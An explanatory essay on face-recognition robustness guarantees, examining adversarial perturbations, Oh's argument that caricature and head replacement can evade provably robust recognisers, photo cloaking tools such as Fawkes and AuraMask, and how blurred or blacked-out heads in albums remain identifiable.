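# Caricature, head replacement and the limits of robustness guarantees for person recognition

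## What a robustness guarantee promises about a recogniser

Face recognition is the automatic identification of people from images of their faces. Companies and governments use it for surveillance and access control, among other things. A recogniser is a model that identifies the person in an image or determines whether two images show the same person. Small, deliberate edits to an image can make a recogniser give a wrong answer, and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to build recognisers that resist them. Some of this work leads to a robustness guarantee, a statement that the recogniser's answer stays the same under every edit of a certain kind. Such guarantees usually don't cover caricature or head replacement, and the right answer for an image edited in either way is unclear.

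Suppose a recogniser correctly names a woman, Anna, in an ordinary photo from a birthday party, and its makers call it robust. The photo is then edited in three ways. The first copy has added noise so faint that it looks like the original. In the second, a cartoon filter has turned the photo into a caricature with a long chin and tiny eyes. In the third, an image generator has replaced Anna's head with a different one and blended it with her neck and the background. Almost everyone would say that a robust recogniser must still name Anna in the noisy copy. Whether it must do so in the other two depends on what "robust" means and on whether "Anna" is still correct.

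### How a face recogniser compares two photos

In nearly all current face recognisers, software finds the face, aligns it to a standard position and crops it, usually to a square of 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network then turns the crop into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) explains that the same embedding serves two tasks. In verification, the recogniser compares the embeddings of two photos to decide whether they show the same person. In identification, it searches a collection of known people for the nearest embedding.

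The network is trained to make embeddings using photos labelled with names. Belabbaci, Wani and Terhörst (2026), in *Learning to Attract and Repel*, trained a recent recogniser on about 5.8 million images of 85,742 people. Training moves each photo's embedding, a list of 512 numbers, towards a centre for that person and away from everyone else's centres. The researchers removed everyone in the test sets from the training data, so the tests show how well the recogniser handles the faces of people it was not trained on.

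The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face recognition benchmark, uses the standard formula:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two faces count as a match if their similarity is above a threshold t.

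The embeddings in this example are invented and have three entries instead of several hundred. Suppose Anna's reference photo has the embedding (2, 1, 2), the party photo has (1, 2, 2), and a photo of a stranger has (2, −2, 1). Each has length 3. For Anna's two photos, the products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and dividing by 3 × 3 gives a similarity of 0.89. For Anna's reference photo and the stranger's photo, they add up to 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, which gives 0.44. With a threshold of 0.6, the recogniser accepts the party photo and rejects the stranger. With a threshold of 0.4 it would accept both, and with 0.9 it would reject both.

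The choice of the threshold t is a trade-off, which *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) describes as one between security and usability. The false accept rate is the probability that two photos of different people score above t. The false rejection rate is the probability that two photos of the same person score at or below t. Engineers usually set t to meet a fixed false accept rate, then report the true accept rate, the share of same-person pairs that still match. No value of t suits every recogniser. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026), on previews of cosmetic surgery, draws a reference line at 0.6 but warns that the proper threshold depends on the implementation, the preprocessing and the acceptable rate of false matches.

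IJB-C is a large benchmark of still photos and video frames, many of them blurred, badly lit or partly covered. Belabbaci and colleagues report true accept rates on it of 97.65% at a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000, 96.58% at 1 in 10,000 and 94.83% at 1 in 100,000. According to *TEMPER* (2026), the benchmark has 19,557 same-person comparisons and 15,638,932 different-person comparisons. At the strictest of these settings, the recogniser therefore accepts about 156 different-person pairs as matches and rejects roughly 1,000 same-person pairs.

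Smaller test sets cannot support such figures. Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older benchmark, has 3,000 pairs of images showing different people. *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation, points out that at a false accept rate of 0.01%, the maximum allowed by the NIST and FIDO requirements it cites, a system would wrongly accept fewer than one of those pairs on average.

### Adversarial examples and the limit on them

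An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gives a different answer, although people see hardly any difference. *Image Manipulation against Learned Models* (Oh, 2018), a doctoral thesis at Saarland University, traces the idea to 2003 and early work on spam filters. Interest grew sharply after 2014, when researchers showed that nearly invisible changes could make neural networks misclassify images.

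In the invented example, faint noise might move the embedding of the party photo from (1, 2, 2) to (−1, 2, 2). Its similarity to the reference photo then falls from 0.89 to 0.44, and the recogniser no longer matches the party photo to Anna. An attacker can also aim for a false match with another person. *STYLEAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that missed matches may help criminals avoid surveillance, and false matches may let the wrong person past an access check.

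"People see hardly any difference" is not something a computer can check, so researchers put a limit on distance in its place. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) describes the convention that most earlier work had settled on. An edited image x′ counts as a valid adversarial example for x only if

‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ ε

for some small number ε. All the images that satisfy this inequality form the Lp ball of radius ε around x. The p stands for the way of measuring. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) lists the common choices: L0 counts the pixels that differ, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, and L∞ takes the largest single change. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and Oh describes it as a proxy for how obvious the edit is. In one part of their training, Shapira and colleagues used an L∞ limit of 24/255. Under that limit an attacker may change every pixel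 of a photo, but each by no more than 24 steps on a brightness scale of 255.

### The guarantee and its allowed set

A guarantee covers all the edits within some limit at once. Write f(x) for the recogniser's answer on a photo x, and S(x) for the allowed set, the collection of edited versions of x for which the guarantee is meant to hold. The guarantee is then:

for every x′ in S(x), f(x′) = f(x)

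In verification, f(x) is "match" or "no match" against a fixed reference photo, and the guarantee holds if the similarity stays on the same side of the threshold t for every image in S(x). The allowed set S(x) is often an Lp ball, but the formula also allows other sets, such as all copies of x rotated by up to five degrees.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) write in *SoK*, a survey of machine learning security, that one can measure a system's security only against the goals and capabilities of the adversaries it is meant to withstand. The allowed set is one way to specify those capabilities. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can change the photo in other ways.

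A proof of the formula is a certificate, and certificates are hard to obtain for large networks. Most published figures are for robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has edited them within stated limits. In practice the attacker is one particular program, and the result can depend heavily on how long it runs. Shapira and colleagues tested an attack called DiffPrivate, which edits faces with an image generator, against a standard recogniser. Robust accuracy was 98.15% after 10 steps of the attack, 41.67% after 70 and 41.20% after 250, with the same recogniser and the same size limit on the edits in each run. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack may lower. A certificate avoids this problem because it also covers edits that nobody has tried.

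A certificate establishes only that the answer stays constant over the allowed set. A recogniser that answers "Anna" to every image satisfies the formula for any allowed set. Showing that the answer is also correct takes two further assumptions. Let c(x) be the correct label of x. The first assumption is that the recogniser is right about the original photo, so f(x) = c(x). The second is that every image x′ in the allowed set has the same correct label as the original, so c(x′) = c(x). Then f(x′) = f(x) = c(x) = c(x′), and the recogniser is right on the whole allowed set.

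If the recogniser is wrong about the original photo, the guarantee preserves the mistake. Such mistakes can easily happen without an attacker. In the hardest part of *UFPR-PEs*, which has covered faces, low resolution and profile views, the scores of same-person pairs drop so far that they overlap heavily with the scores of different-person pairs.

The assumption about the allowed set causes more trouble of the two. Suppose S(x) contains an image whose correct label is a different person. If the recogniser is right about x, the guarantee means it gives the same answer for that image, where the answer is provably wrong. A guarantee over a larger allowed set is therefore not always better.

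The semantic class of an image is the set of all images with the same correct label, which here means the same person. A semantics-preserving edit keeps the image in its class, while a semantics-changing edit moves it out or makes the label unclear. The guarantee protects a user only as far as S(x) lies within the semantic class of x.

Some allowed sets in actual use seem to cross this line. Shapira and colleagues also built an attack that moves a face through the latent space of an image generator, whose internal coordinates control traits such as age and pose. They limited how far the face could move and asked 181 people whether pairs of photos showed the same person. Participants were right about roughly 85% of unedited same-person pairs. For pairs edited at the largest distance, they answered "same" only 33.2% of the time. Shapira and colleagues treat that setting as a stress test, but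 a recogniser that rejected those pairs would have agreed with most participants, and each rejection would still count as a failure under robust accuracy.

The guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside S(x), where the recogniser's answer may change or stay the same. A recogniser might well name Anna from her caricature, but not because of a guarantee about faint noise.

### Why pixel distance is a poor stand-in for meaning

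Small shifts and rotations show the problem with Lp balls most clearly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and that Anna's dark hair (0.1) meets a pale wall (0.9) at a sharp edge. If the whole photo moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels along the edge change from 0.1 to 0.9, so the L∞ distance between the two photos is 0.8. That is more than eight times a limit of 24/255 (about 0.09), so the shifted photo is outside the ball even though no viewer would notice the shift.

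*Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) makes the same point about rotations and shifts for all p-norms. For faces, the practical harm may be limited because cropping moves each face to a standard position, which undoes much of a shift before the image reaches the network. However, a guarantee for the norm ball does not establish that the harm is limited.

An Lp ball can leave out harmless edits and still contain images with a different correct label. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) observes that a change with a small Lp norm, such as removing a few important edges, can alter what people see, and that two images from different categories can be very close together.

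A better choice of p would probably not solve this. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) ran a behavioural study and found that no value of p fits what people perceive as a small change. Several more elaborate measures also failed, including the distance between a neural network's internal representations. Person recognition is also a harder problem than the one they studied, because a change can look large, as a new haircut does, and leave the person the same.

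An alternative is to define the allowed set by the edit itself. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* does this with three numbers: an angle of rotation, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. This works well for edits with a few natural parameters, but it is much harder to see what the parameters would be for "every picture of Anna".

### Recorded, perceived and predicted identity

All of this assumes that each image has a correct label. An edited image of a person has at least two candidates: the recorded identity, which is the person who was in front of the camera, and the perceived identity, which is the person human viewers think the image shows. The predicted identity is the person the recogniser names. In a sharp photo of a friend, all three are normally the same. Face benchmarks generally treat the recorded identity as correct, whereas the definition of an adversarial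 example depends on what people see.

*Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PerceptFace, a tool designed to separate the identity people perceive in a photo from the one recognisers predict. It alters the face so that recognisers assign it a new identity, while keeping the visible changes small, especially around the eyes and mouth. For each of four recognition models, with thresholds set for a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000, more than 90% of the altered faces did not match the originals. In a separate test, 30 participants looked for a celebrity in sets of nine photos. Three of the nine showed the celebrity, and PerceptFace had altered one of those. Participants picked out the altered photo in 513 of 564 valid answers (90.96%). The test was fairly easy, since it used famous people and favoured photos that showed the upper body. Participants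 could also use hair, clothes and the two unaltered photos of the celebrity as cues. It is unclear how well they would recognise someone they had met once from an altered passport photo.

Milder disagreements occur in ordinary photo editing. *FED-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for changes of facial expression, compared automatic measures of identity with human judgements. Agreement ranged from 0.54 to 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. Among measures based on the face alone, similarity between embeddings from ArcFace, a widely used open recogniser, agreed most with human judgements. In a user study for the face editor *LaTo* (2025), ArcFace scores conflicted with people's preferences 46% of the time. That figure is harder to interpret because participants judged the pictures in light of the editing instruction, and an unchanged picture gets a high identity score without following the instruction.

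Anna's three edited copies come out as follows. "Open" marks an entry that depends on who is looking.

| Edited copy | Recorded identity | Perceived identity | Predicted identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | Anna | Anna | Anna, if the noise is within the allowed set |
| Caricature | Anna | Open: friends may see Anna, strangers may see only a cartoon | Outside a guarantee for faint noise |
| New head | Anna | Open: friends may know her dress and her company, strangers see another woman | Outside a guarantee for faint noise |

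For the noisy copy, the recorded and perceived identities agree, so a recogniser that gives another name has made an error. For the new head, they differ, so whether the recogniser has made an error depends on which identity is the standard. A recogniser that fails to name Anna is wrong by the recorded identity, even though her face is no longer in the picture, but right by what a stranger would perceive. One that named her from her dress would be wrong by the stranger's standard. The caricature raises the same difficulty less sharply, since the drawing may keep enough of her face for a friend to recognise. Oh had these two edits in mind when he argued that a recogniser could be robust within the semantic class and people could still hide from it.

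## The 2018 argument that privacy edits can escape a secure recogniser

In Oh's thesis, a person who edits her photos to stay anonymous and a criminal who edits an image to fool a machine face the same mathematical problem. Oh spends most of the thesis working out the consequences of this similarity. Near the end, in the argument about caricature and head replacement, Oh says that the similarity has a limit.

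### A goal, a set of edits and some knowledge

Oh uses the term "manipulator" for anyone who edits data before a model receives it. The manipulator has a goal, a set of possible edits and some knowledge of the model f. An edit T may apply to a single photo or to a whole album.

Someone who wants to fool an image classifier has two aims. The model should give a wrong label, and the change should be hard to notice, because a system may simply reject an image that someone has obviously altered. These aims conflict, since stronger edits are usually easier to see. Oh combines them into one score, the utility U(T), and the manipulator looks for the edit with the highest score:

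max over T of U(T)

For a photo x with correct label y, one version of this problem is to find the change δ that minimises

log f_y(x + δ) + λ‖δ‖₂

Here f_y is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, so the first term falls as that probability falls. The second term grows with the size of the change. The number λ sets how much weight the manipulator gives to staying unnoticed.

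A user who wants to hide from a recogniser has a problem of the same form, because she also wants the photo she posts to look natural. If she only wanted to avoid recognition, she could delete every pixel.

In practice a manipulator rarely knows exactly which model will receive the image, so the utility depends on both the edit and the model, U(T, f). One approach is to give each candidate model a probability and maximise the average utility. Oh has two objections to this. The probabilities are hard to justify, and the model's owner may change the model in response to the edits. Oh therefore prefers the worst case:

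max over T, min over f, of U(T, f)

The manipulator finds each edit's lowest utility across the candidate models, then picks the edit with the highest minimum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that edit A has utility 0.9 against one model and 0.3 against another, while edit B has 0.6 and 0.5. If both models are equally likely, A has the better average (0.6 against 0.55), but the worst-case rule picks B because it guarantees at least 0.5 whichever model is in use. Knowledge that rules out candidate models can raise this guarantee. If the manipulator learns that the second model is not in use, she can switch to A and be sure of 0.9.

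### Why privacy and security look like one game

Suppose that each side's payoff depends only on recognition, and let p be the share of photos in which the recogniser identifies the right person. The recogniser's payoff is p and the user's is 1 − p. The payoffs always add up to 1, so any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. This is a constant-sum game, which is equivalent to a zero-sum game because subtracting a constant from a player's payoffs does not change that player's best choice.

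A guarantee for either the user or the recogniser limits what the other can achieve. If a recogniser identifies people in at least 90% of photos under every edit in some set, no edit in that set can hide people in more than 10% of photos. If a user can keep the recogniser from identifying people in more than 7% of photos, no counter-measure available to the recogniser can raise its success rate above 7%. For this reason, Oh describes user privacy and model security as dual problems. Oh asks which side will win as technology improves, but the thesis leaves the question open.

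### The game over faint edits

Oh worked out one such game in detail. The user posts photos of heads with faint perturbations added, and the recogniser may process each photo before identifying the person. The photos come from PIPA, a collection of personal pictures from Flickr, and the test setting has 366 people. The main recogniser, built on the GoogLeNet network, identifies the right person in 87.8% of unedited photos. The edited photo must stay within an L2 distance of 1,000 from the original. For comparison, two blurred photos that Oh shows are 4,107 and 5,666 away from their originals.

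Many perturbations that initially fool a recogniser are fragile. DeepFool stops changing the photo as soon as the model misidentifies the person, and it cuts recognition to zero. But the user has to resize the result and round its pixel values to whole numbers before posting it, and this alone brings recognition back to 51.8%. Oh's method, GAMAN, keeps pushing the photo towards the most likely wrong name even after the model has misidentified the person. Recognition is 4.0% after the same conversion.

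The recogniser has six strategies in this game. It can use the converted photo as it is, or it can shift it, add noise, blur it, crop it, or average its scores over all of these. The user also has six. She can use plain GAMAN, or a version computed to survive one of the four counter-measures or all of them. Oh measured the recognition rate, in per cent, for every pairing:

| Edit prepared against | Conversion only | Shift | Noise | Blur | Crop | All four |
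|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain GAMAN) | 4.0 | 6.6 | 15.0 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 9.9 |
| Shift | 2.5 | 2.3 | 11.6 | 18.5 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Noise | 5.8 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 23.6 | 16.6 | 9.1 |
| Blur | 0.4 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Crop | 2.6 | 2.2 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| All four | 0.7 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

The user picks a row and the recogniser picks a column, neither knowing the other's choice. If she has to commit to one row, her best choice is the edit prepared against blur, whose highest recognition rate is 8.6%. She can lower that maximum by choosing at random, using this edit with probability q and the edit prepared against all four otherwise. The expected recognition rate is then 8.6q + 5.2(1 − q) if the recogniser adds noise and 5.8q + 9.5(1 − q) if it blurs the photo. These are equal, at about 7.3%, when q is about 0.61. The other four columns give lower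 rates, so the recogniser can achieve at most about 7.3% against her.

The recogniser can also guarantee a recognition rate of at least 7.3% by adding noise 52% of the time and blurring 48% of the time. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two players' best guarantees are equal in every finite game of this kind. For three other networks, Oh found that the user could limit recognition to between 4.9% and 8.5%.

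The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Both sides use and know the same model, and the owner does not retrain it on edited photos. Each side also knows the other's full list of strategies. A user who did not know about the noise strategy would always prepare against blur and expect a rate of at most 5.8%, but a recogniser that added noise would reach 8.6%. The photos show only heads, so the recogniser gets little help from clothes or surroundings. The 7.3% figure is an average over test photos and random choices, so it is not a guarantee for any particular picture.

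The game also treats every recogniser as an opponent, but a user may be happy for her own photo service to sort her albums by name. Oh computed perturbations for this case too. With one of them, GoogLeNet identified the right person in only 8.7% of photos, while AlexNet, an older network whose accuracy the user wanted to improve, did so in 97.9%, up from 83.8% without any edit.

### Photo cloaks and later recognisers

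The assumption of a fixed model looks weakest given what happened to photo "cloaks", faint perturbations that people add to their pictures before posting them. The best-known tool is Fawkes, released in July 2020 and downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021. Unlike Oh's edits, it targets the training stage. A company builds its recogniser from cloaked photos collected from the web, and the recogniser should then fail on an unedited photo of the same person, such as one from a security camera. Researchers call this data poisoning.

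Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photos of 530 celebrities. The cloaks raised an older recogniser's error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%. The researchers then tried two ways a company might respond. In the first, they ran the cloaking tools on other people's photos and trained the recogniser on both the cloaked and the plain versions. Its error rate was then no higher for cloaked users than for anyone else.

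The second response was just to use a newer recogniser. An updated Fawkes from April 2021 caused a 100% error rate in the recogniser it was designed against, but it failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier, and against a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey still worked against MagFace but not against the adapted CLIP.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues attribute these failures to the user having to act first. Nobody can take back a photo that a company has already collected, so its cloak has to work against every future recogniser, whereas a future recogniser only has to cope with that one cloak. Updating the cloaking tool doesn't solve the problem. When half of a user's photos carried the old Fawkes cloak and half the new one, even the recogniser that the new cloak targeted had an error rate of only 6%. They conclude that people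 need legislation, and that cloaks may do harm by encouraging people to post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

They also point out that the advantage reverses when someone edits the picture to be recognised, because the recogniser's owner then has to commit first. Oh's user does edit that picture. But a photo in an online album stays there, and an adversary can run a new recogniser on it years later, so in practice the user has often committed first too. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues computed perturbations of ordinary object photos against leading models of 2015. The perturbations worked well on models from that time but had almost no effect on much later ones. The 7.3% in Oh's game probably wouldn't hold against much later recognisers either.

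Newer cloaks have better reported results. Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, present FaceCloak, which needs one photo of the user. It generates a few synthetic portraits from that photo and computes a single cloak that suits all of them. Across six recognisers, the cloak prevented a correct first match in 85% to 88% of cases on average, depending on which model the researchers used to compute it. These rates are against existing recognisers, and given the history of Fawkes, there is little reason to expect them to last. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026), on cloaks that stop image generators from learning a face, reports that most of the protection disappears when a large image model regenerates the picture. Recogniser owners may therefore have another counter-measure, since they could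 try regenerating photos before running the recogniser.

### The argument in steps

All of these edits are faint, and they leave the person in the photo the same. They are the kind of edit that a secure recogniser should withstand. Oh's closing argument concerns what a user can do once recognisers actually withstand them:

1. An attack on a recogniser's security must preserve the meaning of the image, which here is the identity of the person.
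2. A privacy edit must stop the recogniser from naming the person, and the result must be pleasant enough for an album or a social network. It need not preserve meaning.
3. Neither requirement contains the other. Some pleasant edits change the meaning, and some edits that preserve it are unpleasant.
4. A recogniser could therefore be robust within the whole semantic class and still fail on a pleasant edit outside it.
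5. Progress in model security therefore does not necessarily reduce user privacy.

Oh gives caricature and head replacement as examples of pleasant edits that change the meaning. The modest conclusion follows from the premises, because the two problems are dual only while both sides consider the same set of edits, as in the game with faint perturbations. Once the user may choose from a different set, a guarantee for the recogniser no longer limits what she can do.

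How much privacy she keeps depends on her alternatives. She can make an edit inside the semantic class or outside it, and better security reduces only the value of edits inside it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faint noise has a utility of 0.9 for her and a new head has 0.7, since she would rather keep her own face. If a robust recogniser lowers the utility of noise to 0.1, she switches to the new head and loses 0.2, instead of the 0.8 she would lose if noise were her only option. The switch doesn't help with photos she has already posted with faint noise.

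The step from 3 to 4 shows only that the recogniser *could* fail on edits outside the class, so each kind needs its own test.

### Four regions, and edits that hide a face only from people

The two requirements divide edits into four regions. For now, "same person" means that viewers would still recognise her.

| | Pleasant to use | Unpleasant to use |
|---|---|---|
| **Same person** | Faint noise | Heavy make-up patterns on someone who wears none |
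| **Different person or unclear** | A new head that blends into the photo | A black box over the face |

The make-up comes from a family of tools that paint patterns onto a face in the photo to confuse recognisers. Yahn and colleagues say that these tools protect well, but that the make-up is often highly visible and people who don't wear any may not want it.

The table doesn't show whether a recogniser can still name the person, which can differ from whether people can. Most privacy tools are designed to stop machines from recognising a face. *FoggySight* (2020), which proposes a way to defeat face search services, treats hiding from human viewers as a separate task for stronger methods. Some researchers have instead tried to make faces that only machines can recognise.

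Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, built a tool of this kind for companies whose staff inspect stored face photos. An inspector might recognise a celebrity in a hotel's photos and reveal where she is staying. The tool generates an artificial face and combines its attributes, such as skin colour, hair and apparent age, with identity features that a recogniser has extracted from the real face. The resulting portrait looks natural and seems to show someone else.

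Twenty-six participants tried to match such portraits to one of eight candidates, and could also answer "no match". They were right 91.5% of the time for original photos and 25.4% for edited ones. Yet when the researchers compared edited faces with their originals using Face++, a commercial recogniser, every similarity score was above the matching threshold.

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Forbes*, achieved something similar with pictures too distorted to use as ordinary photos. Their method divides the face into a grid of 49 blocks, averages and warps them, and adds noise and colour changes. It then adjusts these distortions until the embedding is close to that of the original face. Fifteen volunteers tried to find the same person among five reference photos and succeeded 24.2% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The recogniser AdaFace correctly judged 98.7% of pairs with one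 distorted photo, compared with 99.8% for the originals. These results may depend on the recogniser, since the method tunes each picture to the embeddings of particular networks.

Both edits belong in the bottom row of the table, with Wang and colleagues' portraits on the left and Kim and colleagues' distorted faces on the right. A user who chose either edit to hide from a recogniser would fail completely. Changing what people see is therefore not enough for privacy from machines, because a recogniser can still identify the original person in a picture that looks like a stranger.

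### Which identity defines the semantic class

The argument depends on whether "semantic class" means a person's recorded or perceived identity. Oh puts "person identity" in brackets after the term but does not specify which.

If a photo's meaning is its recorded identity, the person who stood in front of the camera, then no later edit can change it. Even giving Anna a new head preserves the meaning of her photo, so premise 3 fails. Robustness within the whole class also becomes impossible. If someone paints Anna's photo and a photo of another guest, Ben, entirely black, the two images become identical, but a robust recogniser would have to answer "Anna" to one and "Ben" to the other. On this reading, some edit always defeats the recogniser because an edit can destroy all the information in a picture. This gives no special role to caricature or head replacement.

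If identity means who viewers perceive in the photo, the argument works as Oh seems to intend. Strangers no longer see Anna once her head is replaced, so the photo falls outside her class and a guarantee for that class does not cover it. However, the boundary of the class then depends on who is looking.

However, Anna's privacy depends on the recorded identity, because she doesn't want anyone to connect the photo with her. If a recogniser names her from her dress and the people beside her, it is wrong when judged by the perceived identity, but she is still exposed. This could realistically happen, because Oh's own recogniser combines the face with the body and the scene. The argument therefore needs perceived identity to define the semantic class and recorded identity to decide whether the user has managed to hide. It can consistently use both, but a recogniser that becomes more secure by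 one standard may also become more accurate by the other.

A company that wants to find people has good reason to train for the recorded identity. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this by training a recogniser on cloaked photos labelled with the true names. A company could do the same with caricatures, which keep some of the face's proportions. It is harder to see how this would work for a head that an image generator invented without using the original, because the new face contains nothing about Anna and she could be identified only from the rest of the picture.

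### Whether attackers have to preserve meaning

Premise 1 is true of adversarial examples as researchers usually define them, but less clearly true of attackers. Oh's reason for the requirement is that a system may reject an obviously altered image. This gives attackers a reason to avoid suspicion, but an edit can change an image's meaning without looking suspicious. For example, a well-made picture of a different person looks like an ordinary photo.

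Some attackers don't need to avoid suspicion. A man who wants to get past a street camera can wear a mask. Viewers then can't tell who he is, so he has left his semantic class, but he has still achieved his goal. Oh mentions that some governments have banned masks for fear of crime, which suggests that they see this as a security problem. Other attackers change identity on purpose, for example by blending two faces in a passport photo.

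If security includes these cases, the set of attacks becomes much larger and overlaps more with the edits a privacy-minded user might choose. An operator who wants to name everyone on a street would then gain exactly what the user loses. Premise 1 is best read as a claim about what current guarantees cover. On that reading, Oh's conclusion holds for those guarantees, but it may not hold for everything an operator would call better security.

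The two sides still differ in what happens when a recogniser returns no match. A door lock that detects an altered face and rejects it keeps the attacker out, whereas a social network's recogniser that detects an altered photo and gives no name leaves the user unidentified, as they wanted. Better detection can therefore improve security without reducing privacy, which is impossible in a constant-sum game. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector that found photos cloaked with Fawkes or LowKey with 99.8% precision and 99.8% recall. They warn, though, that the police might take a particular interest in people who use such tools, in which case detection would harm the user even without a name.

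### Whether users accept visible edits

Premise 2 requires edits that people like, and Oh does not test whether people like caricatures. The best evidence on visible edits comes from *AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026), a set of photo filters that imitate popular Instagram filters and also disturb the face's embedding. The researchers started from the observation that few people regularly use tools like Fawkes, partly because changes meant to be invisible are noticeable enough to spoil a photo.

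In a study of AuraMask, 630 people saw an original photo next to a second version and rated how acceptable they found the edit. The second version was either an unchanged copy or a photo edited with one of two older tools, Fawkes and LowKey, or one of four AuraMask filters. The study had two rounds, the second with clearer photos. In the first round, three of the four AuraMask filters, including a black-and-white one called Moon, scored significantly higher than both Fawkes and LowKey. In the second, all four beat Fawkes, but only Moon beat LowKey.

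Moon also changed the pictures most by the researchers' measure of similarity, while LowKey changed them least and was among the least acceptable. This supports part of premise 2. A pleasant edit need not be small, and a limit on distance, such as the one in Oh's game, is a poor guide to what users like.

There are two reasons not to take the result further. Participants judged photos of strangers, and people may be stricter about their own faces. They also rated the weaker of two versions of each filter. Lagogiannis and colleagues trained that version against a single recogniser, ArcFace, and measured how often each of three recognisers still matched an edited photo to its own unedited copy:

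| Edit | ArcFace | VGGFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 86.4% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
| LowKey | 97.4% | 97.0% | 47.0% |
| Moon, version that people rated | 0.8% | 99.6% | 87.4% |
| Moon, stronger version | 1.1% | 7.7% | 9.6% |

Matching a photo to its own copy is the hardest case for a privacy tool, so these rates are higher than a user would normally face. Even so, the version of Moon that people rated protects almost only against ArcFace. The stronger version protects against all three recognisers, including FaceNet, which the researchers had left out of its training. But the stronger filters sometimes alter the nose or add ghostly features around the person, and the researchers excluded them from the user study because they assumed people would dislike them. The study therefore doesn't show that any one filter is both well liked and widely effective. The protection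 also weakens if the recogniser's reference photo has been through the same filter, and anyone with the software can apply it.

Lagogiannis and colleagues answer critics of cloaks by arguing that permanent protection is the wrong standard for people with few resources. A filter can protect them for a while, and its users can plausibly claim to like how it looks. This defence is fair, provided that users know the filter's limits.

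AuraMask has a more basic limitation as evidence for Oh's argument. Its filters are visible, but they keep a photo within the semantic class on either reading of identity. A black-and-white photo of Anna, for example, is still plainly a photo of Anna, so a recogniser that was robust throughout the class would still identify her. Oh's argument depends on people accepting pictures in which they no longer look like themselves, and liking a colour filter is weak evidence that they would.

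## Head replacement in social media photos

Head replacement goes further than a colour filter. It replaces a person's head in a photo with a generated one and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Researchers turned to this edit because the usual methods, blurring a face or covering it with a black box, spoil the photo and protect people less than one might expect. Oh first measured how little protection those methods give, then tested head replacement.

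### Blurred and blacked-out heads

Oh used PIPA for both studies, a dataset that was also used for the game over faint edits. It has 37,107 photos from Flickr users' albums, with 63,188 labelled heads of 2,356 people at conferences, at weddings and on holiday. Annotators drew a box around each head, even when the person had turned away from the camera.

The recogniser, called naeil, computes separate embeddings for the head, the body and the scene, and a simple classifier uses these to score every person it has been trained to recognise. It learns each person from about ten photos tagged with that person's name.

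In the same-event tests, a tagged photo and a test photo may show Anna at the same party in the same dress. For the different-event tests, Oh checked by eye that the date or the person's appearance had changed, for example because of a new hairstyle or another season. The share of people that naeil named correctly from a single photo was:

| Head in the photo | Same event | Different event |
|---|---|---|
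| Visible | 91.5% | 47.4% |
| Blurred | 84.3% | 23.5% |
| Black box | 80.1% | 14.0% |
| Chance | 1.0% | 4.7% |

Chance is the success rate of the best guess made without looking at the photo. It is higher in the second column because that test has 65 people instead of 366.

Within an event, a black box over the head barely helps to hide the person. Across events it helps a lot, although the recogniser still does about three times better than chance. These results are for a recogniser trained only on visible heads. When Oh retrained it on blurred heads, its accuracy on blurred heads across events rose from 23.5% to 28.8%. Retraining made little difference for black boxes, which leave nothing in the head region to learn from.

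### How photos in an album expose each other

A person searching an album by hand would not look at each photo in isolation. If Anna's head is blurred in one photo, another may show her face and the same dress. Oh built this kind of reasoning into a larger system. It links the people in an album's untagged photos to each other and chooses all their names together, so as to maximise

(1/|V|) Σ φ(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) + (α/|E|) Σ ψ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

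Here φ(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) is naeil's score for giving the name Yᵢ to the person in crop Xᵢ, and |V| is the number of such crops. A second network estimates ψ, the probability that two crops show the same person. The second sum runs over linked pairs that receive the same name, |E| is the number of links, and α sets their weight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that naeil scores a crop with a blacked-out head at 0.3 for Anna and 0.4 for her friend Clara. Considering that crop alone, the system would name Clara. A second crop with a visible face scores 0.9 for Anna and 0.1 for Clara. Because the dress is the same in both crops, the matching network gives a probability of 0.8 that they show the same person. With α = 1, naming both crops Anna gives (0.3 + 0.9)/2 + 0.8 = 1.4. Naming both Clara gives 1.05, and using different names gives at most 0.65. The system therefore names Anna in both.

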